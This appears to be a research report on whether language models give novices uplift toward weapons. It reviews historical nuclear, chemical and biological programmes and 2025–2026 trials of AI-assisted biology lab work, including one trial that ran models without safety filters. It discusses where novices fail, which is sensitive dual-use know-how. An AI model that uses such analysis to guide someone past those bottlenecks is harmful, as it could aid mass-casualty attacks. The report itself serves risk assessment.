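Translating an encoded answer, such as a lace chart, takes the key and some patience. Someone who has never knitted could write the chart out in words almost as quickly as an expert, though the expert is slightly better at spotting mistakes, because a row with the wrong number of stitches will look odd to them. Expertise matters more when the code is a notation that people in the field use every day, since they can read it without the key. A beginner with a complete key can still get to the same words, but more slowly.

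After decoding, both readers have the same pattern, but the expert is much better placed to use it. The encoding adds roughly the same amount of work for each reader and doesn't change the difference in their skill. Duguid's objection applies to the background knowledge needed to use the pattern. It applies much less to the key, which is a finite list used only to recover the original wording.

Expertise matters much more with abstract output. Suppose an outline leaves *n* choices open and a reader has a probability *q* of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all of them right at the first attempt is:

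P(all correct) = *q*ⁿ

The invented readers below have an outline of a shawl with five open choices. Each choice has four options, only one of which works.

| Reader (invented) | Chance of getting one choice right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 25% | 0.1% |
| Knows a little | 50% | 3% |
| Competent knitter | 75% | 24% |
| Expert | 90% | 59% |

The expert is 3.6 times as likely as the guesser to get any single choice right, but about 600 times as likely to get all five right. If both received the full pattern in code, the guesser would no longer have this particular disadvantage, because the pattern would already specify the choices.

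The gap is smaller when the task gives useful feedback. A knitter who can check each choice separately needs at most 20 attempts, even by guessing. If only the finished shawl shows whether the choices were right, guessing could take 1,024 attempts. The gap also shrinks when several options would work, as with the laser builders, who could have used roughly shaped electrodes. To judge how much protection an omission provides, an evaluator should ask how quickly a wrong guess would show up and how far off it could be without spoiling the result.

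An expert who already knows the approach an outline describes gains nothing from it. The person likely to gain most knows enough to complete the outline but had not thought of the approach. Abstract output is therefore more useful to people who already have most of the knowledge, and it may help them a great deal if it supplies the one idea they were missing. So a vague answer is less reassuring when the person misusing the model is trained.

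This contrast between encoded and abstract output is an inference. Teece's costs and Szulanski's weights both suggest that prior knowledge affects how well people can use what others give them, but neither researcher compared a coded document with an incomplete one. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by giving people with different levels of skill the same harmless instructions in plain words, in code or as an outline, and seeing who completes the task. If the inference is right, the gap between experts and beginners should be about the same for plain and coded instructions and wider for the outline.

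### Where firms are a poor model

Most of this evidence comes from organisations that were trying to help each other, or had at least agreed to. A Swedish manufacturer that licensed its process wanted the licensee to succeed, and could send engineers if the manual was not enough. Someone working in secret cannot ask whoever wrote a procedure to visit, and may be afraid to ask anyone for help. Firms also have premises, suppliers and trained staff before the transfer begins. On these points, the industrial studies probably make the task look easier than it would be for a lone or clandestine actor.

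Other differences work the opposite way. Szulanski told the companies to leave out practices that one person could perform and to prefer transfers that had shown signs of difficulty. Some of the trouble he measured would have come from getting many people to change how they worked together, which a lone actor doesn't have to do. A factory also has to produce goods of steady quality at a reasonable cost for years, whereas a harmful actor may need a crude result only once. Contact between units can be slow and awkward, while a chatbot is available at any time. But the chatbot can't watch what the user is doing.

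The largest gap in the evidence is that the studies include almost nobody who started from zero. Szulanski's recipients were working units in the same line of business as the source, and Kogut and Zander could not collect detailed data on recipients at all. The studies can show that prior knowledge makes a difference among people who already have a fair amount, but not how much is enough, or whether someone with very little could build it up along the way by asking a model.

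## What did weapons programmes gain from documents?

Weapons programmes resemble a harmful actor's situation more closely than factories do. Most worked in secret, and some had detailed documents but no access to the people who wrote them. Nobody can observe how the same programme would have gone without its documents, so researchers have compared copies with the original, and programmes that had plans with programmes that didn't.

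### The Soviet and British copies

The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project between 1942 and 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos design laboratory, spied for the Soviet Union. According to the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, he handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test. Soviet spies collected much more. *Notes on Dark Sun*, which draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, mentions one batch of about 3,000 pages in 1944 and about 10,000 pages in the files after the war.

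Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, was already developing his own bomb but decided that copying the American one was safer. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that Khariton named 70 people he wanted for the new design centre and had to explain why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. Engineering caused more trouble than physics, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy.

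The documents may still have helped, even though the Soviet bomb took four years. The Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war and had to create an industry to produce fissile material, the nuclear material a bomb needs. Without Fuchs, the work might have taken six years, or ten. His information, together with an official American report published in 1945, gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work, but he had an obvious reason to emphasise what his own people had done.

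Britain had experienced people as well as information. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but they had left their written records behind, and a 1946 American law ended the collaboration, so former members of the team compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because his spying had helped him remember the work well.

The British hoped the manual would spare them most of the work done at Los Alamos, but were largely disappointed. In 1944, planners expected a postwar research centre for both reactors and weapons to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952, the programme had over 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. The Los Alamos veterans could list the bomb's components, but they often didn't know how to make them. The team also changed the design because of a safety worry, so the result was not really a copy.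 Other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled workers, which caused some of the delay and was unrelated to knowledge.

MacKenzie's chronology allows a rough comparison of the first five programmes:

| Programme | Start to first test | Years | Help from an earlier weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | Detailed description, no experienced designers |
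| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 | Manual from memory, more than 20 Los Alamos veterans |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | No sign of copying, no experienced designers |
| China | about 1955–1964 | 9 | General nuclear training and scraps of design data from the Soviet Union |

France apparently copied nothing and took as long as Britain. But France started eight years later, when much more nuclear science was in print, so the comparison doesn't show that the manual and the veterans made no difference. MacKenzie warns that urgency, money and the production of fissile material all affect these figures, and that they can't be used to work out how long it takes to design a bomb.

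### Livermore, Pakistan and Libya

The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, is a clearer case because it did not have to produce its own fissile material. It opened in September 1952, and staff with the right clearance could consult Los Alamos's diagrams and data, but few of them had designed a nuclear weapon before. Their first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first was too weak to destroy its tower. A third test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's first success came in March 1955.

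Dennis uses Livermore to show how hard the task is even with equal access to classified information. But the laboratory had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and its first two designs used a new approach. Their failures are therefore better evidence about adapting written knowledge than about following it. Livermore could also tolerate failed tests, and it held its first test within seven months of opening, while the Soviet team prepared for four years.

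The first tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, including that of the Soviet copy. MacKenzie accepts that this counts against the strongest version of the argument for tacit knowledge. A programme with good documents and plenty of time could apparently make a bomb that worked the first time, even if it had to relearn a lot along the way.

Pakistan may have had even more help. US officials said that China gave it the detailed design of a successfully tested bomb. Dennis, relying on press reports, adds that China also supplied enough fissile material for two bombs in 1982. According to MacKenzie, Pakistan still needed several years to master the design, and one US official remarked that owning a cookbook doesn't guarantee a cake on the first try. Dennis thinks China's help had a minimal effect on Pakistan's speed. That effect is hard to judge, because several years could still be a large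 saving if the alternative was a decade, and the evidence for the help itself comes from officials and reporters, not from Pakistani records.

Libya tried to buy a complete system from A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad and apparently promised to supply everything Libya needed to produce weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used such a system, and notes that the country would have depended on its supplier for the necessary skills. He may be right, but the full system seems never to have arrived, and Libya renounced its programme in 2003, so the case does little to show whether Libya could have used it.

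Iraq got further with its purchases. Its nuclear programme began in the mid-1970s, searched the published literature thoroughly, and acquired relevant software and a lot of specialised equipment. It had not produced a bomb by the Gulf War of 1991, and experts disagree about how close it was. MacKenzie mainly blames a lack of skilled people. An Israeli air raid in 1981 also delayed the programme by destroying its probable source of fissile material and forcing it onto a harder route.

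Documents look more useful in other cases. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) calls written knowledge "extraordinarily helpful" to several national programmes and gives the example of a 1960 technical report that aided Iraqi scientists. She also describes how Iran lost a number of machines because its technicians did not know about one small precaution in handling the parts. Engineers found the cause by trial and error, which probably took weeks. Once known, the precaution could be written down in one sentence, as could the laser builders' discovery that rough electrodes were good enough.

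Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreign weapons scientists. These programmes educated their own people and sent some abroad for training, often at civilian laboratories. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Iran may be a partial exception, since Dennis cites later reports that a former Soviet weapons scientist had taught its engineers. States that used documents usually had trained people to read them, so it is hard to say how much the documents would have helped untrained readers.

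### Uninventing the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from this history that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if countries stopped designing them and the last designers trained no successors. Physics textbooks would survive, and perhaps the blueprints too, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to recreate the missing skills. That would take time and effort, and other countries might notice.

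In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the original project's theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had taken on extra work but mainly because the practical problems were much harder than anyone had expected.

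Interviews with American designers supported the same conclusion. The designers said that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained, and that even the best computer programs required a lot of judgment. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. Some of the testimony came out of a political fight over banning nuclear tests, in which designers had a reason to say that computers could not replace them, although colleagues who favoured a ban also thought judgment was necessary. Most of the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, where small errors matter more than they would in a crude one. Some of the knowledge that Los Alamos had to add may also have been ordinary written knowledge from engineering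 or metallurgy, which the physicists lacked but could have got from a library or an engineer.

The hydrogen bomb fits their argument less well. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than it had. The two sociologists concluded that tacit knowledge probably matters more for a country's first nuclear weapon than for later ones. They also accepted that civilian reactors teach some of the relevant skills, and that a programme could now buy equipment that earlier programmes had to invent. Their findings did not rule out that people prepared to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

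With so many exceptions, "uninvention" is too strong a word, but the exceptions are consistent with a weaker claim, that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme. Dennis calls this lack a "show slower" and thinks its main value is the time it gives other governments to respond. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, alongside dismantling its institutions and its network of materials, and changing what the weapons mean to people. This is more plausible, because a state that kept its factories and its reasons for wanting a bomb could relearn the skills and would still have a motive to do so.

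The knowledge that an atomic bomb was possible spread easily after August 1945. MacKenzie credits this knowledge, along with the perceived threat from the West, for the Soviet Union's sudden change from a modest research effort to a top-priority programme. Britain's test in 1952 then helped persuade the French that a country did not have to be a superpower to build a bomb. Knowing that a bomb was possible gave governments no instructions, but it changed what they were willing to spend. An abstract answer from a model could have a similar effect on a capable group, although it would be much less convincing evidence than an explosion.

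### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might next acquire nuclear weapons, to find out how far people could get without secret documents. The National Security Archive (2025) identifies the participants as David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both with new doctorates in physics, and Robert Selden, who joined in 1965. Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a credible weapon using only public literature and unclassified technical support, such as computing. The laboratory made them communicate with the supervising committee in writing, in case facial expressions gave something away.

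They finished in three years, with three person-years of work by the official report's count. The design work ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, and the laboratory then sent Dobson and Selden to brief the CIA and other agencies. In an announcement, the State Department called the design workable. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a senior designer, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

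Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted that the experiment had succeeded. Censors had removed most of the report, including its verdict on the design. The surviving fragments of a critique by two reviewers indicate that the laboratory's own calculations differed from some of the team's figures and that its confidence in the result was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected that the bomb would have been much weaker than the one dropped on Hiroshima, if it worked at all. Papers released since then somewhat strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. In a briefing from the period, Frank treated its success as an unclassified fact. But the reasons for that judgment are still secret, and nobody built the device.

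The experiment assumed that the Nth country already had explosives plants, workshops and fissile material. One appendix estimated that the plants to produce that material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that scientific know-how was not the limiting factor. That may be true of design, but the experiment left out manufacturing, where the Soviet and British programmes had most of their difficulties.

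The three physicists also had help that an isolated group would lack. According to Nautilus, they could describe a test in writing and send it through an intermediary to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. Feedback from experienced people is valuable even without advice. When asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

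If their design was sound, a stolen blueprint would have saved this team at most three person-years of design work. That is little compared with the work of the thousand or more people in Britain's weapons programme. The uplift from a design document was low for the team because their baseline was already high and design was a small part of the task. A tested blueprint would still have offered more certainty than their own calculations. Frank thought stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts, but that passing on understanding was "much more difficult".

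### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s, and the contrast between the two efforts is unusually clear. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed both efforts in *Aum Shinrikyo* with the help of former insiders. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was ready to spend millions of dollars on the weapons. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

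Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it believed to be biological weapons in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have fallen ill. Its chemical attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study, said the difference was that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while work with bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". A virologist with little experience of bacteria led the cult's biological work.

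That explanation is reasonable, but the chemical and biological work differed in more than tacit knowledge. The cult could buy what it needed for its chemical work on the open market, but it avoided legitimate suppliers for its biological work, presumably because it feared that an order could be traced. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the most likely reason for the failure is that the cult never had a dangerous form of either organism it tried to use. He adds that several other obstacles would probably have stopped it anyway.

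Mismanagement caused some of the failure. The cult released material even after a test on mice showed no toxic effect. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara. In 1990, after three leaders were arrested over a land purchase, the cult feared a police raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, losing the work. Bleek concludes that bungling contributed as much to the failure as the difficulty of the task.

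These distinctions affect how much a better document could have changed:

| Case | Knowledge | Management | Secrecy | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Little experience of large-scale production | Engineering leadership came late | Only a small circle saw Fuchs's papers at first | A whole industry to build |
| British atomic bomb | Patchy practical experience | Disputes over skilled staff | US law cut off contact | Limited fissile material |
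| Livermore's first tests | Few experienced designers | A choice to try something new, and rivalry with Los Alamos | No formal barrier | No shortage |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | Too few skilled people | An overambitious plan | Some purchases intercepted | Main source bombed in 1981 |
| Aum's biological weapons | Little experience of bacteria | Exaggerated reports, ignored test results | Avoided suppliers, dismantled facilities | Probably no dangerous organism |

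Written advice helps most with the first column, and only with the parts of it that people can put into words. It might also help an actor avoid some management errors, but a correct answer is of little use to a group whose members are afraid to report bad news. Aum, for example, carried on even though it already had the result of the mouse test.

### Biological weapons programmes run by states

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found similar problems in state programmes. She argues that what she calls intangible factors, such as how an organisation shares knowledge, constrained small programmes like South Africa's and Aum's just as they had larger ones. Secrecy made things worse by restricting the spread of knowledge. A scientist who may not discuss a problem outside a small team cannot get help from colleagues who might already have solved it.

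Her argument is partly about management, so it doesn't imply that every obstacle is a skill that can't be written down. George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, summarises her view that knowledge of civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into weapons expertise, and that new tools, including AI, require new expertise. The claim about new tools is less secure, because PCR also required new skills when it appeared, and companies then built most of them into a machine.

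Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess these threats, looked at the people the Soviet biological programme left behind. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States worried that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their expertise. *Bioweapons proliferation* uses a former weapons facility in Kazakhstan to argue that officials need some way to measure how far such people's tacit knowledge erodes over time. Someone who can make a written protocol work may lose that skill even though the protocol stays the same. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel writes that how this kind of knowledge moves between countries is poorly understood. In the nuclear field, Carrigan reports, the expected exodus of Soviet scientists to rogue states never happened.

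Vogel's Iraqi case concerns the opposite error. *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, a Georgia Tech notice about her work, lists the "mobile bioweapons labs" as an example of how social and political factors shape American assessments. US officials presented these laboratories as a serious threat before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but investigators found none afterwards. Assessments that start from what is technically possible can credit an actor with a capability it does not have. The Iraqi case is therefore an intelligence failure and provides no evidence about what documents can do.

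### The Norwegian attacker

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the strongest historical argument on the other side in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They describe the Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. He had no formal training in the field and worked alone from written sources, yet completed a complex series of chemical steps. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments are wrong to assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge.

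Brent and McKelvey use this and other cases to list "elements of success", the things a person must get right in a technical project, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures. They argue that a language model can describe these elements in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory task that is also relevant to dangerous viruses, and judged the guidance accurate. They believe models could already guide a motivated user to develop a biological weapon.

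The Norwegian case refutes the strong claim that written instructions are never enough. It shows that someone without formal expertise can sometimes complete a difficult and dangerous technical task from text, with nobody there to teach them. It also goes further than Danzig's remark about recipes, which was about trained people.

It carries over to biology less well. The man worked with chemicals, and Aum found recipes more useful for chemical weapons than for biological ones. His manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained an organism or the ability to use one. He may never have tried, so this doesn't show that he failed, but his success with chemicals isn't direct evidence about biology. Brent and McKelvey also picked cases in which people succeeded, which can show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

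Their tests of the models fill only part of the gap. Accurate guidance meets the conditions that an answer be correct and specific, and today's models would probably do better than those of 2024. But the tests don't show whether an untrained person could use the guidance, because nobody had to carry it out at a lab bench.

Jia and colleagues, and Brent and McKelvey, are right that the need for tacit knowledge does not guarantee safety. The nuclear programmes suggest that lacking this knowledge mostly causes delay, which a state can often tolerate. A lone attacker may run out of money or patience, or get caught, though a task that needs only basic skills may involve little delay.

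### Cases that nobody has counted

All of this rests on a small number of cases. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and release biological weapons as an aerosol: Aum's, and the anthrax letters sent through the US mail in 2001. Suppose five similar groups had all failed. Even if each had a 45% chance of success, that would happen about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the failures would be consistent with any chance of success from zero to almost half.

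The records are also uneven. Every nuclear programme since China's has been covert, and much of what outsiders know comes from leaks and official briefings. Japanese investigators paid little attention to Aum's biological work because it had hurt nobody, and apparently no one questioned the key members about it in detail until Danzig's team did. MacKenzie and Spinardi had to use histories whose authors had not set out to separate tacit from written knowledge.

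Successes may be missing from the record because a state has kept its weapon secret or because nobody has recognised an attack as deliberate. Failures can go unrecorded just as easily. Aum sprayed material near the Japanese parliament and Narita airport in 1990 without the authorities noticing. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. If the cult had stopped before it turned to sarin, its biological programme might never have entered the record.

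## Do language models help novices do laboratory work?

In a controlled trial, researchers know how many people attempted a task and how many failed, which the history of weapons programmes doesn't show. They can also compare people who used the model with a control group who didn't. Researchers ran such trials in biology laboratories partly because models were doing so well on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. That score shows that the model has useful knowledge, but not that someone who has never worked in a laboratory could use it.

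### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous content.

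Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use as a research tool. Together they represented the work of recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a procedure and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The internet group could watch videos and read forums, but could not ask anyone for help. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

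| Result | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The first row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Its P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. The difference on the cell task just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059) and passed it among people who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. The cell task results are the trial's best evidence of uplift, but the task is one of several comparisons, and excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection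 against bias that random assignment gives.

### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

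Measured as a difference instead of a ratio, the uplift is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −10 to +7 by a standard calculation from the same counts. That is good evidence against a very large effect on these novices. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points. The 17 virologists in the survey were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects, were the most accurate, but even they expected models to double the success rate.

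The trial can't rule out that they were right about the doubling. Going from 6.6% to 13% would be a gain of just under seven points, which is inside the interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Missing a doubling matters when the harm is catastrophic, because doubling a small chance of success doubles the expected number of successes among the people who try.

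The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. It is still probably the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests that some help is more likely than none but that an average increase much above 2.5-fold is unlikely.

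They also split the tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on every step except finishing the DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and the same people are counted at each one, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead for several steps. A separate analysis that allowed for the order of the steps put the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. It is hard to say whether getting further would have led to more completions in a longer trial. More time might have been enough, or both groups might have got stuck at the same difficult point.

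### Bad advice and unskilled hands

The results of the individual tasks don't fit very well with the idea that tacit knowledge is what stops novices, though some people took the overall result as confirmation of it. Experts had expected the cell task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it on their own, and models helped most with that task. Assembling DNA involves a good deal of computer work, which should suit a language model, but the model group had no advantage in finishing it. The idea does have some support, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

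In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on one decision in the assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them.

| People in the model group who | Original count | Reanalysis |
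|---|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original count, a request was correct if it included the right pieces, even if the participant had also asked for several wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others had the right combination but the wrong method.

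On the corrected count, 12 of the 29 people who had what they needed succeeded, or 41%, compared with 12 of 56, or 21%, on the original count. The other 31 were attempting something that could not have worked, however good they were at the bench, so the original count made the lack of manual skill look worse than it was. Choosing the pieces takes no dexterity. These people failed because they lacked the right information, which the models were there to supply. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often produced incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong materials.

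The 41% is a maximum, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because the people who chose badly might also have made mistakes by hand. The 29 who chose well may have been more careful in general. If better advice had put all 60 on a workable path and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. Correcting this one decision might therefore have roughly doubled success on this task. Other difficulties would have remained, since more than half of those who chose correctly still failed.

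The wrong choices can't all be blamed on the models. Some participants probably asked poor questions or gave too little context, and the internet group, which had no model, did not do much better at the task. The reanalysis shows that bad information caused many of the failures that had looked like bad technique, but not how many people would have chosen correctly without a model.

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked at newer models, and report that those from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems reasonable, although their evidence is about the quality of the advice, and a novice would still have to carry it out.

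### Bigger gains on paper

Trials without a laboratory have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

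The result is substantial, but the multiplier overstates it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the comparison with them less favorable to the models. The study was also fairly small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people who could program did the longer computing tasks. On one of those tasks, both groups received the key research paper at the start, which probably narrowed the gap between them.

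The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a different exercise, in which people without a scientific background wrote a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those with models had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that success was almost five times more likely, which mistakes odds for probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34% with a model, which is 3.4 times as likely. If half had, it would mean 82% with a model, which is 1.6 times as likely.

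The institute checked some of the AI-written procedures in a real laboratory, which makes its grading more credible than grading by opinion alone. But the novices in this comparison only had to write procedures, not carry them out. According to Transformer, the institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a model. That doesn't establish uplift without a matching figure for people who had no model. A few novices in both of Active Site's groups also succeeded.

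In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports that the control group scored 25% on average, a group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and a group using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Each group had only eight to ten people. The ratio of the Opus 4 group's score to the control group's was 2.53. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It judged 2.53 too close to 2.8 and gave Opus 4 stronger protections.

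Those percentages are scores on a grading scheme, not chances of success, so the ratio of 2.53 does not mean that participants with Claude were two and a half times as likely to succeed. Every participant in the trial, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. If success means a plan that would work, nobody in either group succeeded and the measured uplift was zero. The ratio also could not have reached the company's fivefold threshold, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans from everyone else would have given a ratio of only 4. The result still has some meaning, because a plan with fewer errors may be easier to repair.

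The most recent planning trial is even harder to interpret. Reflection AI had 20 novices, none with a scientific education, spend five hours planning how to recreate a dangerous virus. Ten used its new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that people can also download and run themselves. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives average scores of 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

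The trial had no group without a model, so it can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. It can only compare the two models, and it has too few people to do that well. Even the direction of the difference is ambiguous. Beam declines many more dangerous biology requests than Kimi K3 does, so its users may have scored lower because it refused to answer, not because it was less capable.

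| Trial | What participants did | Without a model | With a model | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished | Risk ratio 0.79 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based problems | About 5% correct | About 17% correct | 4.16 times as accurate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Wrote a procedure | Not reported | Not reported | 4.7 times the odds |
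| Anthropic | Up to two days of planning | 25% of marks | 63% of marks | 2.53 times the score |
| Reflection AI | Five hours of planning | No such group | Mean scores of 0.4 and 6.6 | None against a baseline |

### Why a large gain on paper can be small at the bench

Part of the gap comes from how the trials keep score. Planning exercises and tests give credit for each thing a person gets right, while a laboratory task usually works or doesn't. Suppose a task has ten steps and all of them must go right. Without help, a novice has a 50% chance at each step, and with help the chance rises to 70%. If the steps are independent:

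| Invented example | Average marks out of 10 | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 5 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1% |
| With a model | 7 | 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8% |

A grader would see a clear improvement in the marks. But in a trial with 77 people in each group, we would expect about two people to finish with the model and none without it. That is far too few to distinguish from luck, even though the model would have multiplied the chance of finishing by almost 30. So a disappointing laboratory result doesn't always mean the help was small.

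In practice, help is rarely spread so evenly. If a model makes nine steps certain but leaves the tenth with a 5% chance of success, the chance of finishing all ten is still only 5%. The 2025 trial looks more like this, because the models helped with the cell task, which many people could do anyway, and did little for the DNA assembly and virus production, where most people failed.

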